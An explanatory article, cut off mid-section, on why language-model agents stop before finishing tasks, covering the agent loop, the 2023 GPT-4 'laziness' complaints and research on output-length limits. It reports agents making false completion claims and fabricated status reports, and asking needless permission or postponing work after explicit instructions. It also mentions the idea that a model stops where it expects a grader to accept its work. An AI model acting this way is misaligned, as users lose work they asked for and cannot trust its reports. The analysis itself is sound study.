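# Why language-model agents stop before the work is done

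## What premature stopping is and how an agent's turn ends

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling tools such as a command line or a file editor and reading the results until it hands back an answer. Premature stopping happens when an agent ends its turn while required work remains that it could and should have done. Users and developers often call this laziness. Premature stopping is unrelated to "early stopping" in machine learning, where engineers halt a model's training before it begins to memorise its examples.

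The words "could" and "should" both narrow the definition. An agent that lacks the password to a server it needs could not have finished the job, and an agent that pauses before deleting a customer database probably should not have continued.

Models still stop early despite large gains in ability. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes goal-directed runs that last several days. The guide also warns that the model stops early in rare cases, though it gives no rate. Newer models need similar advice. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the guide to Claude Fable 5.2 covers "finishing long tasks", and the guide to the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 covers "early stopping in long agent prompts".

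### The agent loop

An agent has two parts. The model only generates text. The rest falls to the harness, the software around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools and determines what happens when the model stops. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other companies' agents follow much the same steps:

1. The user sends a request. The harness joins it to some standing instructions, a description of the available tools and any earlier conversation. The result is the prompt.
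2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which generates a response one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.
3. If the response contains a tool call, meaning a structured request such as "run this command", the harness carries it out and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats.
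5. When the model produces a message with no tool call, the loop ends. The harness shows that message to the user and waits.

Anthropic gives an example in the documentation for its agent software. A user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. On the first pass, the model runs the tests and three fail. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three succeed. On the fourth, it reports the fix in one sentence without calling a tool, so the loop ends.

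Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the agent's final message, which can include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic and GitHub use the word for a single pass through the loop, so their documentation is confusing to read alongside his. Bolin's sense is the useful one for premature stopping, because the user regains control only when the whole turn ends.

The harness does not judge whether the work is complete. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's coding agent, describes the harness as "purely mechanical". It runs tools when the model requests them, and the model's output alone determines when to stop. In a sample program from Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the code checks one field after each response, which records why the model stopped generating. If the reason is anything other than a tool call, the loop ends, without any check of what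 the message means.

A message with no tool call ends the agent's turn, whether it says "Next, I'll fix the tests" or "Done". If the model had attached a call to the file editor to the first message, the harness would have run the edit, and the sentence would have been just a progress note. Anthropic's suggested instructions for Fable 5.1 describe a step the model has settled on as "something to run, not to announce".

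GitHub's agent uses separate signals for the two kinds of ending. It sends one every time the loop ends, which means only that the agent is ready for another message. It sends the other only if the model explicitly marks the task as complete, which it may never do in ordinary chat. A program that treats the first signal as proof of success will accept unfinished jobs as complete.

Some turns end for reasons outside the model's control. A developer can cap the number of passes or the money spent, and the harness stops the agent when it reaches the cap. In Anthropic's test-fixing example, a cap of two passes would have stopped the run before the edit. A response can also hit a length limit, or the software can crash. None of these is premature stopping in the sense used here, though they can look the same to the user. Anthropic's software labels each ending, so a developer can usually tell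 a cap from a normal finish.

### Training, prompts and the context window

A model learns when to end its turn. It finishes a message by generating a special marker, and training shapes the probability of that marker as it does the probability of any word. Most explanations of premature stopping are therefore about training.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The pretrained model writes fluently but doesn't reliably answer requests. Developers then train it to imitate example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model learns both the content and the style of the examples, including how long they run and where they end.

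In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or a program grades them, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is called an episode. An agent's episode may include hundreds of tool calls, and the decision to stop is part of the behaviour being graded. If the grader accepts half-finished work, training reinforces stopping halfway.

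After training, a developer can steer the model with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's request. The developer can use it to make the model act as a customer-service assistant, or ask before running certain commands. The prompt may also contain a persistence instruction, which is an instruction to keep working until the task is done. Anthropic's recommended version for Fable 5.1 begins by stating that the model is operating autonomously and that the user is not watching. Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning and work they spend on a request. An agent that does little at a low setting may be working as its developer intended.

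The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens at its release in 2025. Instructions, tool descriptions, file contents, command output and the model's own replies count towards it. Because the harness adds to the prompt on every pass, a long task can fill the window.

Most harnesses respond with compaction, which replaces the long history with a summary so that work can continue. Codex does this automatically once the conversation passes a set size. The summary loses detail, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be missing from it. Those instructions can include the size of the job.

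### Four forms of premature stopping

Suppose a developer renames a function and asks an agent to update the 40 files that call it. The agent finds all 40 files and edits 12. It then writes that 12 files are ready and asks whether to continue. The message contains no tool call, so the turn ends. The developer returns from lunch to find 28 files unchanged, even though the original request covered all 40.

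What the agent writes at that point can vary a good deal while the 28 files stay as they were.

The simplest form of premature stopping is quitting, where the agent ends its turn with work unfinished, often after stating a plan or promise such as "I'll update the remaining files next." Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, deep in a long session, can occasionally end a turn by saying what it will do without making the tool call to do it. When a session gets very long, it may also suggest starting a new one or cut back its own work.

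In a partial handback, the agent returns some of the requested work and leaves the rest to the user. With the 40 files, it might present the 12 edits as a pattern for the developer to copy. In code, the missing part is often a stub, a function with a name but no working body. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5 to developers by saying that it completes full tasks "rather than leaving stubs or placeholders", which suggests that customers had often encountered both.

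A partial handback can also be a postponement, in which the agent puts off the remaining work. In O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship So I Asked It Why*, a developer recounts telling a model that every outstanding item had to go into the current release. The model still kept a list of items for the next release, and quoted the instruction accurately in the same message. This is one person's anecdote, but the accurate quotation shows that compaction had not erased the instruction in this case.

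A needless check-in is a pause to ask for permission or guidance that the request already gave. The question at file 12 is an example, and so is "Shall I apply this?" after a user has asked for a fix. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 notes that users then have to reply "continue" or "go ahead". Having to reply is fine for a programmer working alongside the model, but it wastes hours when the agent was supposed to run overnight. Many questions are necessary, though, and an agent that never asked any would be dangerous.

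The last form is the false completion claim, in which the agent reports an unfinished task as finished, for example by writing "All 40 files now use the new name" when some do not. It can do more damage than the others because nothing in the message gives the developer a reason to check the work. The term does not imply intent to deceive, since an agent that lost count would write the same sentence. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5 to check each progress claim against a tool result nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

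Tests of agents can hide this form of premature stopping. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard evaluations of embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space, do not separately score whether an agent was right to declare the task complete. They therefore group together an agent that never did the job, one that did it but failed to stop, and one that reported success without enough evidence.

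These forms can overlap. An agent can hand back 12 files, promise the rest and ask a question in one message. Distinguishing the forms still helps, because a good explanation of needless questions may explain little about false reports.

### What the word "laziness" settles

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) defines agentic "laziness" as giving up on a problem too soon, answering it only in part, or cutting corners. Anthropic found that training the model to track how much of its context window it has used, along with other measures, was effective at limiting this behavior.

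It directly covers quitting and handing back partial work. Needless check-ins count as stopping prematurely. False completion claims fit less well, because a false report is a separate fault from the shortcut it conceals. "Cut corners" also includes faults other than early stopping, such as a sloppy edit to all 40 files.

The company has reason to put "laziness" in quotation marks. The word suggests that a model could do the work but would rather not, while the definition covers only the model's behavior and doesn't establish its motive, or whether it has one. It would fit a model that had learned to write short answers, one that had lost track of the task, or one that in some sense preferred to stop.

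Researchers who catalogue agent failures also classify them by behaviour. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts failed runs into ten types. It places "premature termination", stopping before the task is complete, among failures of control flow, next to its opposite, carrying on after the task is complete. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws 36 kinds of failure from 55 earlier studies and lists "stopping too early" as one that can arise while an agent plans or while it carries out the plan. The code looks the same whether the agent finished a plan that covered only 12 of the 40 files or gave up on a plan that covered all 40.

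Identifying even the type of failure from a record of the run is hard, and finding its cause is harder. When Bi and colleagues had language models identify the type unaided, the best, GPT-5.1, was right 18.15% of the time. Their own method, which first turns the run into a structured graph of steps, did better but still often failed.

### Seven explanations

Researchers, developers and users have proposed at least seven reasons why an agent might stop at file 12:

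- The example responses in its fine-tuning data were short, so the model learned to produce only about that much work before ending a message.
- Chat training, built on conversations in which a person replies every few sentences, taught it to hand the turn back often.
- Penalties on length during reinforcement learning lowered the score of longer outputs or longer reasoning, and the model learned to stop short.
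- Safety training rewarded caution and deference to people, which made asking before a large change the learned response.
- The rest of the task is beyond the agent's ability, perhaps because the remaining files are harder or because it can no longer keep track of the list.
- Its context window is filling up, and the model wraps up as though it were about to run out of room.
- Training rewarded whatever satisfied a grader, and the model stops at the point where it expects a grader to accept the result.

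More than one of these explanations can be true. Fine-tuning data might set how much work a model usually does in one turn, while a crowded context window might make it stop earlier in a long session. Different forms of premature stopping may also have different causes. For example, safety training is a plausible cause when an agent asks permission to edit file 13 of 40, but an unlikely one when it wrongly reports that all 40 files are done.

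## The GPT-4 laziness complaints of 2023 and their rival explanations

Users and journalists were already arguing over some of these explanations in late 2023, when people began to complain that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had become lazy. Most of the people complaining used it through ChatGPT rather than in an agent loop, so their complaints concern single replies. They mostly describe partial handback.

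### From the first complaints to OpenAI's update

Science Times (2023) reported that on the day after Thanksgiving, ChatGPT told a user to fill in the remaining data without its help. *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?* (Matsakis, 2023) describes more cases. When Matthew Wensing, a startup founder, asked for a list of upcoming calendar dates, the model first suggested that he try a different tool. When he asked for roughly 50 lines of code, it wrote a few examples as a template for him to complete. Wensing concluded that GPT had become "more resistant to doing tedious work". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, ran some informal tests and thought the complaints might be true. According to CFO Dive, he found that the system could still do the tasks but prompted users to do the work.

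Programmers saw the same habit in elided code, where the model writes a placeholder comment such as "# Rest of the code" instead of the code itself. In September 2023, before the November complaints, *Why getting GPT-4 to modify files is hard* (Lu, 2023) described months of trouble with elided code at Sweep, whose software used GPT-4 to edit code automatically. When Sweep had GPT-4 rewrite a file of more than about 50 lines, a placeholder eventually appeared. A person using ChatGPT could paste the missing lines back in, but Sweep's software could not, and in its first few weeks it sometimes replaced large sections of customers' code with placeholders. Lu's team wrote a filter that restored the original lines when it found a comment containing "rest" or "remaining", but it missed other placeholders, such as "Complete the implementation" or just an ellipsis.

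On December 8, 2023, OpenAI acknowledged the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier" in a post from ChatGPT's account on X (OpenAI, 2023). It wrote that it had not updated the model since November 11, that the change was not intentional and that it was looking into a fix. When readers asked how a model could change if nobody had changed it, the company replied that it had not meant the model had changed on its own (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023). It said that differences in behaviour can be subtle, that perhaps only some prompts get worse results, and that customers and employees may take a long time to notice.

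Further posts explained why such a fault could get through testing. OpenAI tests a new model on fixed sets of questions and in A/B tests, which compare results from groups of users given different versions, and then judges whether the new model is better overall. But "training chat models is not a clean industrial process", the company wrote, and two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in writing style, in how often they refuse and in their scores on evaluations. A model can therefore be better on average and still be worse at a particular task, such as filling in long tables.

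On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo, the cheaper, longer-context version of GPT-4 introduced the previous November. In the announcement, quoted by CIO Dive, OpenAI said the model completes tasks such as code generation more thoroughly and "is intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". The update covered only the preview model, as TechRadar's *Has ChatGPT been getting a little lazy for you?* pointed out, so paying ChatGPT users on ordinary GPT-4 might see no difference. On February 4, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that GPT-4 had had a slow start on its New Year's resolutions but "should now be much less lazy". *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'* (Nagpaul, 2024) reported the remark alongside news of a software update.

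OpenAI did not say what had made the model lazy. The Decoder's *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5* noted that the company also did not say what it had fixed.

### The winter break hypothesis

The best-known theory, proposed by users, was that the model might have learned from its training text to do less work in December, when people write less and put off projects. If so, it would do less work when its instructions contained a December date than when they contained a May date.

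Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this on GPT-4 Turbo through OpenAI's API. He sent the same request each time, a code-completion task that asked for machine-learning code without libraries, and changed only whether the system prompt gave the month as May or December. Willison (2023) reports his results. Over 477 responses for each month, the mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. A t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. Lynch's post gives no unit, but according to *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, a summary by the technology team of the Chinese audio company Ximalaya, he counted characters.

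Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce the result, even at a sample size of 240. He also objected to the use of a t-test, which assumes roughly bell-shaped data, because a Shapiro-Wilk test showed that the response lengths did not have that shape. Van der Watt (2023) reports in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* that Arawjo then ran a test suited to such data and found no difference between the months. The Ximalaya summary mentions another attempt, by an unnamed user, with 80 responses a month and p ≈ 0.089.

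The objection about the t-test is the weaker part of this reply. With 477 responses in each group, the averages behave much as the test assumes, even if the individual lengths do not. The failed replications matter more, though not equally. Lynch's figures imply that the lengths of individual responses had a standard deviation of roughly 630 characters. If the true gap were as large as he measured, a study with 80 responses a month would detect it only a little more than half the time, so its p-value of 0.089 is poor evidence against him. A study with 240 a month would detect it about 95% of the time. If Arawjo's samples were that large, his null result is hard to reconcile with Lynch's. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CFO Dive that training text from December might be less detailed, but that the effect was small enough to be chance. Lynch's p-value makes chance an unlikely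 explanation for his result, and nobody established why the two tests disagreed.

Even a real effect of this size would explain little. Arawjo thought the gap was too small for users to notice, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*. Lynch measured length, and a program that is 5% shorter may still be complete, but Wensing received a few examples instead of 50 lines. The timing is also wrong, since Lu was trying to prevent placeholders in September and the wave of complaints began in November.

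### Aider's laziness benchmark

The most careful measurements came from Aider, an open-source tool for editing code by chatting with a model. Its developer already had a set of 133 small exercises, but GPT-4 Turbo left out code on only the two or three with the most code. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a new benchmark designed to make the model leave out code.

A script searched nine popular Python projects for long methods (functions that belong to a class) inside much larger classes, and found 89 suitable files. Each task asked the model to turn one method into a standalone function with the same name and update the calls to it. The script chose only methods that made no use of the rest of their class, so the job was close to cut and paste. Because the tasks require a lot of writing but little reasoning, the benchmark helps separate laziness from inability.

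An automatic test then checked four things:

- The edited file was still valid Python.
- The new function existed.
- The function had about as many syntax elements as the old method, which exposes a body that the model has replaced with a comment.
- The class was still there and had shrunk by about the right amount.

Aider separately counted the tasks on which the model had added "lazy comments", such as new comments containing an ellipsis.

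The main experiment changed only the format in which the model wrote its edits. In Aider's existing format, the model copied out a block of old code and then wrote the replacement. In the new one, it wrote a unified diff, the format Git uses to show changes, with a minus sign before each line to remove and a plus sign before each line to add. With the November version of GPT-4 Turbo, the score rose from 20% to 61%, and the number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4.

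Aider's developer thinks a model writing a diff is less likely to leave informal instructions for someone else to follow, because diffs normally go to a strict program rather than a person. This fits the complaints well, because a placeholder comment makes sense only if a human reader will fill it in. But the developer did not test this explanation separately from the format.

The two sets of figures also measure different things. A rise from 20% to 61% means about 36 more tasks passed, but only eight fewer had lazy comments. Most of the improvement must therefore have had another cause, probably more edits that Aider could apply without errors, or a reduction in omitted code that the comment count missed. The headline "3X less lazy" is based on the drop from 12 to 4, which is a small sample.

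Users had been telling ChatGPT that they had no fingers, or promising it a tip, and some insisted that this worked. Aider also benchmarked this popular remedy, with a prompt saying that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and feared "truncated code trauma". Scores fell with both edit formats. Because the prompt combined four appeals, the result does not show which of them lowered the scores. Prompts about being tireless and diligent also had much less effect than changing the edit format. One user did report longer answers after offering a tip, but longer answers are not necessarily more complete.

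OpenAI's January model did not fix the problem on this benchmark. A post on the forum of the code editor Cursor reported that Aider had found the January model lazier than the November one, but gave no scores. Aider's *Release history* is consistent with the post, since the tool kept its GPT-4 Turbo shortcut pointing at the November version after adding support for the January model. The next release, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, scored 34% and was the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models, according to the news-summary site Best of AI. This result also fits poorly with the winter break hypothesis, which predicts recovery as the year goes on.

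Other models soon did better. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 62.9% on the refactoring tasks and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 72.3%, according to Best of AI's *GPT-4o takes #1 & #2 on the Aider LLM leaderboards* (2024).

### Cost, safety tuning and drift

Some users suspected that OpenAI had shortened the model's answers to save money. Shorter answers need less computing power, which was scarce. Matsakis cites a February 2023 estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run. In mid-November OpenAI paused new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity. But Matsakis found no evidence of a deliberate strategy. OpenAI also had less reason to shorten answers for developers who use the API, since they pay by the token and a shorter answer brings in less money. Lynch's and Aider's tests both used the API, and lazy comments still appeared in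 Aider's.

Cost could have had an indirect effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* mentions a hypothesis that OpenAI had made GPT-4 Turbo cheaper by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and that the model lost some ability as a result. The evidence was that Turbo solved fewer problems than its predecessor on a set of coding tests and often needed a second try. Lost ability could explain wrong answers, but it is a less convincing explanation for a model declining to list calendar dates.

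Others blamed safety tuning, since the model seemed to be refusing more. OpenAI's remark that refusal behaviour varies between training runs makes this possible, but no one produced a test of it. The examples also fit badly. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests might well make it overcautious about medicine or weapons, but Wensing's requests were only dull. (The broader argument that safety training makes agents stop and ask does not depend on this episode.)

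Perhaps GPT-4 had hardly changed, and users were expecting more of it or giving it a wider range of tasks, a possibility raised in one reply to OpenAI's post. Complaints that GPT-4 was getting worse had already followed an update in the summer of 2023, and Matsakis writes that some users then wrongly concluded that ChatGPT was losing its abilities. A Stanford and Berkeley study that July seemed to support them, reporting that accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from about 97% to under 3% in three months. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* found in the study's data that the March version often listed the divisors it needed to check and then declared the number prime without checking any. The study had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would score perfectly. The drop in accuracy mainly reflected a change in the answer GPT-4 gave when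 it skipped the work.

Rising expectations cannot explain everything, though. In Aider's tests, which do not depend on anyone's impressions, a model left out code that it could write in another format. The tests cannot show a sudden decline in late November, because Aider ran them on fixed versions of the models rather than on ChatGPT from week to week.

Two OpenAI employees publicly offered another explanation, that a known software bug caused at least some of the problems. Matsakis reports this but does not say what the bug did, and OpenAI did not respond to her questions.

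The remaining explanation is that the new model itself was lazier. OpenAI said it had made no update since November 11, which rules out a change in the weeks when the complaints spread. The November 11 update could still be the cause, since it came less than two weeks before the complaint that Science Times describes. Aider's figures give some support to this explanation. With the old edit format, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 26% of the tasks even though 28% of the files were too big for its context window. It passed about 36% of the tasks whose files fit, while the November model passed 20% of the whole set. The comparison is rough, because the files that fit were smaller and probably easier. With unified diffs the two models scored almost the same, 59% and 61%. If the November model was lazier, the difference depended heavily on how the developer asked for the code. OpenAI did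 not disclose how it had trained either version, so outsiders could not tell whether shorter example answers, a penalty on length or something else was responsible.

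## The view that fine-tuning data caps how much a model writes

Outsiders could not examine how OpenAI trained GPT-4, but a researcher with an open model can change its example answers, retrain it and measure how much it writes. The idea that short example answers keep a model's output short is therefore one of the easier explanations to test.

During pretraining, a model is trained on millions of books, reports and long articles, yet when asked for a 10,000-word article it may still write 1,500 words, add a conclusion and end. On this view, pretraining teaches a model how texts continue, while supervised fine-tuning teaches it what an answer looks like, and the answers in fine-tuning data are short. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) reports that most sequences in standard fine-tuning datasets are under 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 English words. The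 model could write more, but it has learned to stop at the length of a typical answer.

### How a learned ending becomes a ceiling

The end-of-response token, which technical papers call the end-of-sequence token, marks the end of a message. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, treats it as one more entry in the model's vocabulary, so it has some probability at every step. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) calls this the stop-token probability. If no outside limit applies, the step at which the model generates the token determines the length of the reply.

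Write pₜ for the probability of ending at step t, given that the reply has got that far. The chance that a reply runs past n tokens is then

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If pₜ, the probability of ending the reply at step t, were 0.1% at every step, replies would average 1,000 tokens and fewer than one in a hundred would reach 5,000. In practice pₜ is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and jumps after a closing paragraph, but the chance of reaching a given length still falls as that length increases.

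Fine-tuning shapes pₜ directly. At each position in an example answer, training raises the probability of the token that comes next, which is the end-of-response token only at the last position. In 180,000 chat examples from the fine-tuning data for GLM-4, a Chinese model, 98% of answers had at most 1,000 words and 99.9% had at most 2,000. So about 19 in 20 of the answers that passed 1,000 words ended by 2,000, and only about 180 went further. A request for 10,000 words ought to lower pₜ, but this data contains hardly any examples of such a request followed by an answer of that length.

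A model also seems to have an estimate of its answer's length before it starts writing. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear predictors on the internal states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The predictors estimated the length of the reply from the model's state at the end of the prompt. On ordinary-language tasks, their error was 57% to 88% as large as the error from always guessing the same length. In one model, shifting the internal state along the direction the predictor had learned made answers to school maths problems longer or shorter. In one test, about half of the predictor's advantage came from surface features of the prompt, such as its length and wording. The study did not examine which stage of training had created the estimate.

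A provider's token limit, by contrast, is a number set in the request or by the service. Generation stops when the token count reaches it, often in mid-sentence, as *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) notes. Anthropic's limit covers hidden reasoning as well as the reply. Anthropic warns that at the highest effort settings, Fable 5.1 may draft much of a long document in its reasoning and then write it out again, which can use up the limit. Raising the limit helps when it cut the reply off, but not when the model ended the reply itself.

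Fine-tuned models usually end their own replies. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), they almost never reached a 4,000-token limit, while base models, which have only been pretrained, reached it in up to 4.3% of cases.

### The LongWriter experiments

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provided the original evidence for this view in *LongWriter*. They wrote eight instructions, four in Chinese and four in English, such as "Write a 10000-word article on the history of the Roman Empire". They varied the requested length from 1,000 to 30,000 words and gave the prompts to four open and four proprietary models. To rule out providers' limits as the cause of short replies, they set the token allowance to the maximum each service permitted and checked that it had cut nothing off. Every model's output length peaked at around 2,000 words. The average fell for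 requests beyond 10,000 words because the models refused more often.

They then tested the cause by retraining GLM-4-9B, a base model, on the 180,000 chat examples with the longest answers removed:

| Longest answer kept | Share of examples kept | Longest output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

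The last two rows are the most informative because their training sets were almost the same size, differing by about 3,400 examples, yet the longest output doubled. Still, this result comes from one model at three settings, measured with a handful of prompts.

If short training examples cause short output, training on long ones should lengthen it. But few long examples existed, and a model that stops at 2,000 words cannot write them in one reply. Bai and colleagues therefore built a program called AgentWrite, which first prompts GPT-4o to plan the text, with a main point and a length of 200 to 1,000 words for each paragraph. It then prompts for the paragraphs one at a time, showing the model the plan and everything written so far. GPT-4o produced around 20,000 words this way, compared with about 2,000 in a single reply.

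AgentWrite answered 6,000 real user requests, and the team added the results to the ordinary training data. Models trained on the mixture wrote 10,000 to 20,000 words in a single reply. The conference version, *LongWriter* (2025), compares two models trained identically except that only one saw the 6,000 examples. On requests for 4,000 words or more, that model scored 80.3 out of 100 for length, while the other scored 0 because every one of its answers was under a third of the length requested.

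A less successful variant complicates the claim that a model can "only speak as long as one has read". Bai and colleagues also took 6,000 texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words from pretraining data, had a model invent an instruction to fit each, and trained on those pairs. The resulting model still scored 0 on the longest requests. They blame messy web text and invented instructions that did not resemble real ones. If they are right, a model needs to see realistic requests answered at length, and the longest example in the training data is a poor guide to how much the model can write.

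Short training examples also did not cap length in the later *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on human-written stories of at most 4,000 words. When asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, the model wrote 91% of the requested length on average, well over 7,000 words. The prose was very poor, and the model wrote four times too much when asked for 1,000 to 2,000 words. The starting model could already write long replies, so short examples do not seem to automatically remove a habit that earlier training has built.

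A model can also learn to write at length without long example answers. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning to a base model, with a reward for matching a suitable length. It also gave the model extra pretraining on books and reports. The model writes at great length, sometimes far too much. Rajendhran and colleagues measured its output at 2.2 times the requested length, with heavy repetition. *LongDPO* (2025) had the same aim as LongWriter but gave feedback on each step of the writing, on the grounds that a single score for a whole long text does not show a model which part to improve.

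Models do pick up length from the examples they imitate, though. In *π²* (2026), small models wrote more after fine-tuning on long reasoning examples, and one model's output lengths came to resemble those of the larger model that had produced its examples.

### Whether the ceiling persists

Most models still had this cap in early 2025. *WritingBench* (2025) found that models typically produced no more than about 3,000 tokens, except for Qwen-Max and LongWriter. *LIFEBench* (2025), which tested requests of up to 32,768 words, found that the maximum length models delivered often differed substantially from what their developers advertised.

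By 2026 the evidence was mixed. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) requested stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and *StoryScope* (2026) requested stories averaging about 6,200.

| Model | Words requested | Average words written | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8,000–10,000 | 1,241 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8,000–10,000 | 5,584 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,000–10,000 | 8,929 | Li and colleagues |
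| GPT-5 | 8,000–10,000 | 9,050 | Li and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 6,200 | 2,946 | *StoryScope* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 6,200 | 3,155 | *StoryScope* |
| GPT-5.4 | about 6,200 | 6,651 | *StoryScope* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 6,200 | 6,817 | *StoryScope* |

GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, still wrote under 2,000 words, but the newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded that ceiling, at least for requests of this size. Some models from other developers still had a ceiling, though a higher one. Rajendhran and colleagues report the ratio of words written to words requested for several ranges of length. At the midpoints of those ranges, the ratios imply that Google's open model Gemma 4 31B wrote roughly 3,200 words when asked for 5,000, 3,300 when asked for 7,000 and 3,600 when asked for 10,000. Its output barely grew as the requests got longer, as would be expected from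 a learned ceiling.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell short in that study, reaching 57% of the target length on the longest requests, but a token limit may have contributed. The commercial models were limited to 16,384 tokens, and a 12,000-word story needs about 16,000, which leaves almost no room for hidden reasoning if it counts toward the limit.

Newer models can write too much. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning with a 3,000-word cap on each brief, Claude Opus 5 exceeded the cap in 27 of 30 briefs. GPT-5.4 averaged 2,111 words with the cap and 5,898 without it, so its length depended mostly on the task it was given.

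Strong models still fall short when asked for much longer texts. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) describes asking GPT models for texts of over 200,000 tokens in 20 parts. GPT-5's essays averaged about 313,000 characters, nearly nine times the length of GPT-3.5's. At the usual four characters per token, that is still well under half the requested length. Developers rarely publish their fine-tuning data, so outsiders cannot tell whether longer examples, reinforcement learning or something else raised the limit on output length.

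### Blocking the end-of-response token

If replies are short only because the model has learned to end them, a model that cannot generate the end-of-response token should keep writing well. Two experiments testing this had different results.

In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked mostly older models for documents of up to 500 sections. Every model failed on requests for more than 50. Asked for 40 sections, a model might stop after 10 and end with "I hope these sections are helpful", or skip from an early section to the last. The researchers then set the probability of the end-of-response token to zero until the final section, banned stock closing phrases, and raised the probability of the next section's title once the current section was long enough. On a 100-section story, these changes raised Qwen2.5-7B's average output from 445 words to 15,651, and a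 model acting as judge scored the content the same as before.

In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) only switched off the end-of-text token. They made ten open models, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, write 16,000 tokens of fiction each. At the ordinary randomness setting, a judge scored the openings at about 5 out of 10 and the final sections at about 2.5.

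The judges and tasks differed, so the scores are not comparable, but the methods may explain why the results diverged. The software in He and colleagues' study kept giving the model a new section to write, while Roush and colleagues' models had nothing to move on to. A model that is kept from ending its text may still need a plan for what to write next.

He and colleagues also offer a competing explanation. In a smaller Qwen model, attention to the section requirements in the prompt collapsed shortly before the output went wrong. They list length bias in the training data as one of several possible causes.

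### An agent that makes many short calls

A learned limit on length explains well why a model writes short documents. It may also help explain the placeholder code of 2023, and it could affect an agent that writes a very long file in a single tool call, because the model generates that file as one message and could finish it early by leaving a stub.

The agent that stops after 12 of 40 files is harder to explain this way, because each edit might take a few hundred tokens and no message comes near 2,000 words. AgentWrite is evidence against the view in this case. The same GPT-4o that stopped at 2,000 words in one reply wrote ten times as much when software requested a paragraph at a time. An agent's harness breaks up a long job in a similar way. Roush and colleagues ran coding agents on open models, and those agents issued tens to a few hundred commands in an episode.

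Defenders of the view can extend it from single answers to whole agent runs. On each pass through the loop, the model either calls another tool or writes a closing message. If most example runs in its fine-tuning data ended within 15 calls, it could learn that a job is usually over by then, just as it learned when to end an answer. An agent with even a 2% chance of ending its turn on each pass would get through 40 passes less than half the time.

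The LongWriter line of work measured single pieces of writing, so it doesn't test whether training data also limits how many tool calls an agent makes. A direct test would adapt the original experiment by training copies of one model on example runs cut off at 10, 20 or 40 tool calls, then giving each copy a job that needs 100.

The persistence instruction that Anthropic recommends for Fable 5.1 is hard to explain if the model has learned to stop after a certain number of calls. Much of the instruction's effect comes from its opening sentence about the absent user, which does not mention how much work to do. That sentence could change a learned count only if example runs with an absent user had been longer. A learned count also doesn't explain why the model ends with a question such as "Shall I apply this?" when the user has already asked for the change.

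## The view that chat training teaches models to hand the turn back

On the view that chat training causes premature stopping, agents ask questions like "Shall I apply this?" because they learned from conversations, where such questions are ordinary. In a typical training example, a user asks for something, the model gives a fairly short reply, and the user responds. A model trained on many such examples learns to stop wherever the other person would normally speak.

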